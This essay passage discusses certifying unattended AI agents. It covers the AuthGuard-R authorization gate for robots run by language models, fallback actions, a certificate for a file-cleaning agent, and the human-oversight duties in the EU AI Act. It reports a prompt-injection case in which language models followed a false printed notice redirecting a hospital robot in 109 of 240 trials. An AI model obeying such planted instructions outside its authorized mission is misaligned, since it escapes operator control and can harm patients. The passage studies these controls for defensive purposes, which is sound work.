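A fallback also needs permission. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) describes a system for robots controlled by a language model. Every action must be physically safe and must belong to a mission that an operator has digitally signed. The mission specifies the permitted actions, objects, places and times.

In one example, a hospital robot has to take medicine to Station 101 before 14:30, but a printed notice directs all packages to Station 103 instead. Driving there would be safe, but the operator did not authorise it, so the second gate blocks the trip. In 240 attack trials, the language models followed the false instruction 109 times, and the gate blocked every one of those unauthorised actions.

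Two gates can together leave the robot with no permitted action even if each permits something. Suppose a blocked corridor delays the robot until 14:31. By then its mission has expired, so the second gate may reject every movement, including one that would clear the way for a hospital bed. Standing still might be authorised, but it is not safe there.

AuthGuard-R's small set of pre-approved emergency actions could solve this problem. To guarantee a fallback, the set must include at least one safe and physically possible action for every state the robot can reach. "Stop" is not enough if the robot can be in a doorway or on a ramp. The set should also stay small, since an attacker might trigger an emergency to make the robot act outside its mission. Chepuri and Srivastava note that attackers can already keep robots from working by feeding them false warnings, so attackers can also use a stop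 that is always available to block the task.

Chepuri and Srivastava prove several properties of the authorisation gate, including that the language model cannot give itself more authority and that nobody can reuse an old mission. They also prove that every action in a run passes both gates, assuming that the safety gate and the robot's picture of its surroundings are correct. None of these properties guarantees that there is always a useful action that both gates allow.

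### What a certificate for a software agent would state

The rules for driverless cars suggest what a certificate of unattended operation could contain. The table applies these rules to the file-cleaning agent, using invented details.

| Part of the certificate | Equivalent for cars | Example for the file-cleaning agent |
|---|---|---|
| A bounded task | operational design domain | delete log files older than 30 days from one server, in at most one hour |
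| A list of outside events | normal, critical and failure scenarios | other programs fill the disk, the backup service stops responding, the gate crashes, nobody answers a request |
| A fallback | minimal risk manoeuvre and condition | finish or undo the current step, stop within two minutes and save a report |
| Evidence that the model matches reality | tests, simulations and reports from use | deliberate failures of each service, and a comparison of real runs with the model |

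The task has to be narrow enough for software to recognise when the agent has left it. A car can measure rain or check its position on a map, but an agent may not notice that a request has a purpose its developers didn't have in mind. The limits should therefore be defined by things the gate can check, such as the server's name, the tools and the running time.

The list of events has to include the absence of every person and any delay in a service the agent depends on. It should also cover events that occur together because they share a cause. In San Francisco, the power cut increased the need for remote help and emergency services at the same time. If a hundred file-cleaning agents share one backup service, its failure will trigger all their fallbacks at once, and they may all try to write their reports to the same full disk.

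The certificate then has to include the reasons the fallback is acceptable and how long it remains so. For the file-cleaning agent, stopping protects the old files, but a full disk may crash the server's other programs during the night. Reserving disk space before the run would prevent this, and so would requiring the agent to stop early enough to leave some room. A fallback that is safe for the agent's own task can still harm whatever depends on it, as the waiting cars harmed people outside them.

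The evidence has to cover the fallback as well as normal work. The four assumptions used to infer the real system's safety from the release agent's model are not enough, because the model might include a stop command that does not work in practice. Developers should test the stop command by cutting off the network, the language model and the approver mid-run. If part of the gate is a fallible judge, the certificate can give only a statistical bound for that part and the cases where the bound holds.

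Safe stops and completed work should be certified separately, as with the earlier fallbacks. A developer could certify that a safe stop is always possible, then list the outside events under which the agent can also complete its task. Changes to the tools, the rules or the number of agents would require a new check.

### Whether a person must be able to intervene

Some people object to certifying unattended operation at all. They argue that no list of outside events will ever be complete and that a person can notice a danger the designers did not think of, so a certificate should never replace someone who can step in. When Waymo's cars could not continue by themselves, people had to move them.

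European law partly reflects this view. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to ignore or reverse the system's output, and to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Many software agents, including the file-cleaning agent, would probably not count as high-risk. The Act also applies few of its duties directly to cars that need EU approval. Instead, the Commission must take these duties into account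 when it writes new rules for vehicles.

Article 14 lets the amount of human oversight vary with the risk, the system's autonomy and the context, and it does not require a person to approve every action. But another article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to competent people. It is hard to see how these duties could be met if a high-risk agent ran all night and nobody could check on it or stop it. A certificate that the agent can operate unattended would not remove them.

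A system can let people intervene without depending on them to do so. The EU's rules for cars let a passenger request a stop at any time, but the car must also be able to stop when nobody asks. A software agent can likewise have a stop button for anyone who is available and a fallback that works if nobody is. The stop button in Article 14 depends on such a fallback, because pressing it helps only if the system can reach a safe state.

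Human oversight also has limits. The paid testers in Anthropic's experiment missed most of the dangerous commands, and Waymo's remote assistants fell behind when the cars needed them most. An organisation that relies on people to intervene therefore has to show how many requests they can handle, how quickly they respond and what the agent does while it waits.
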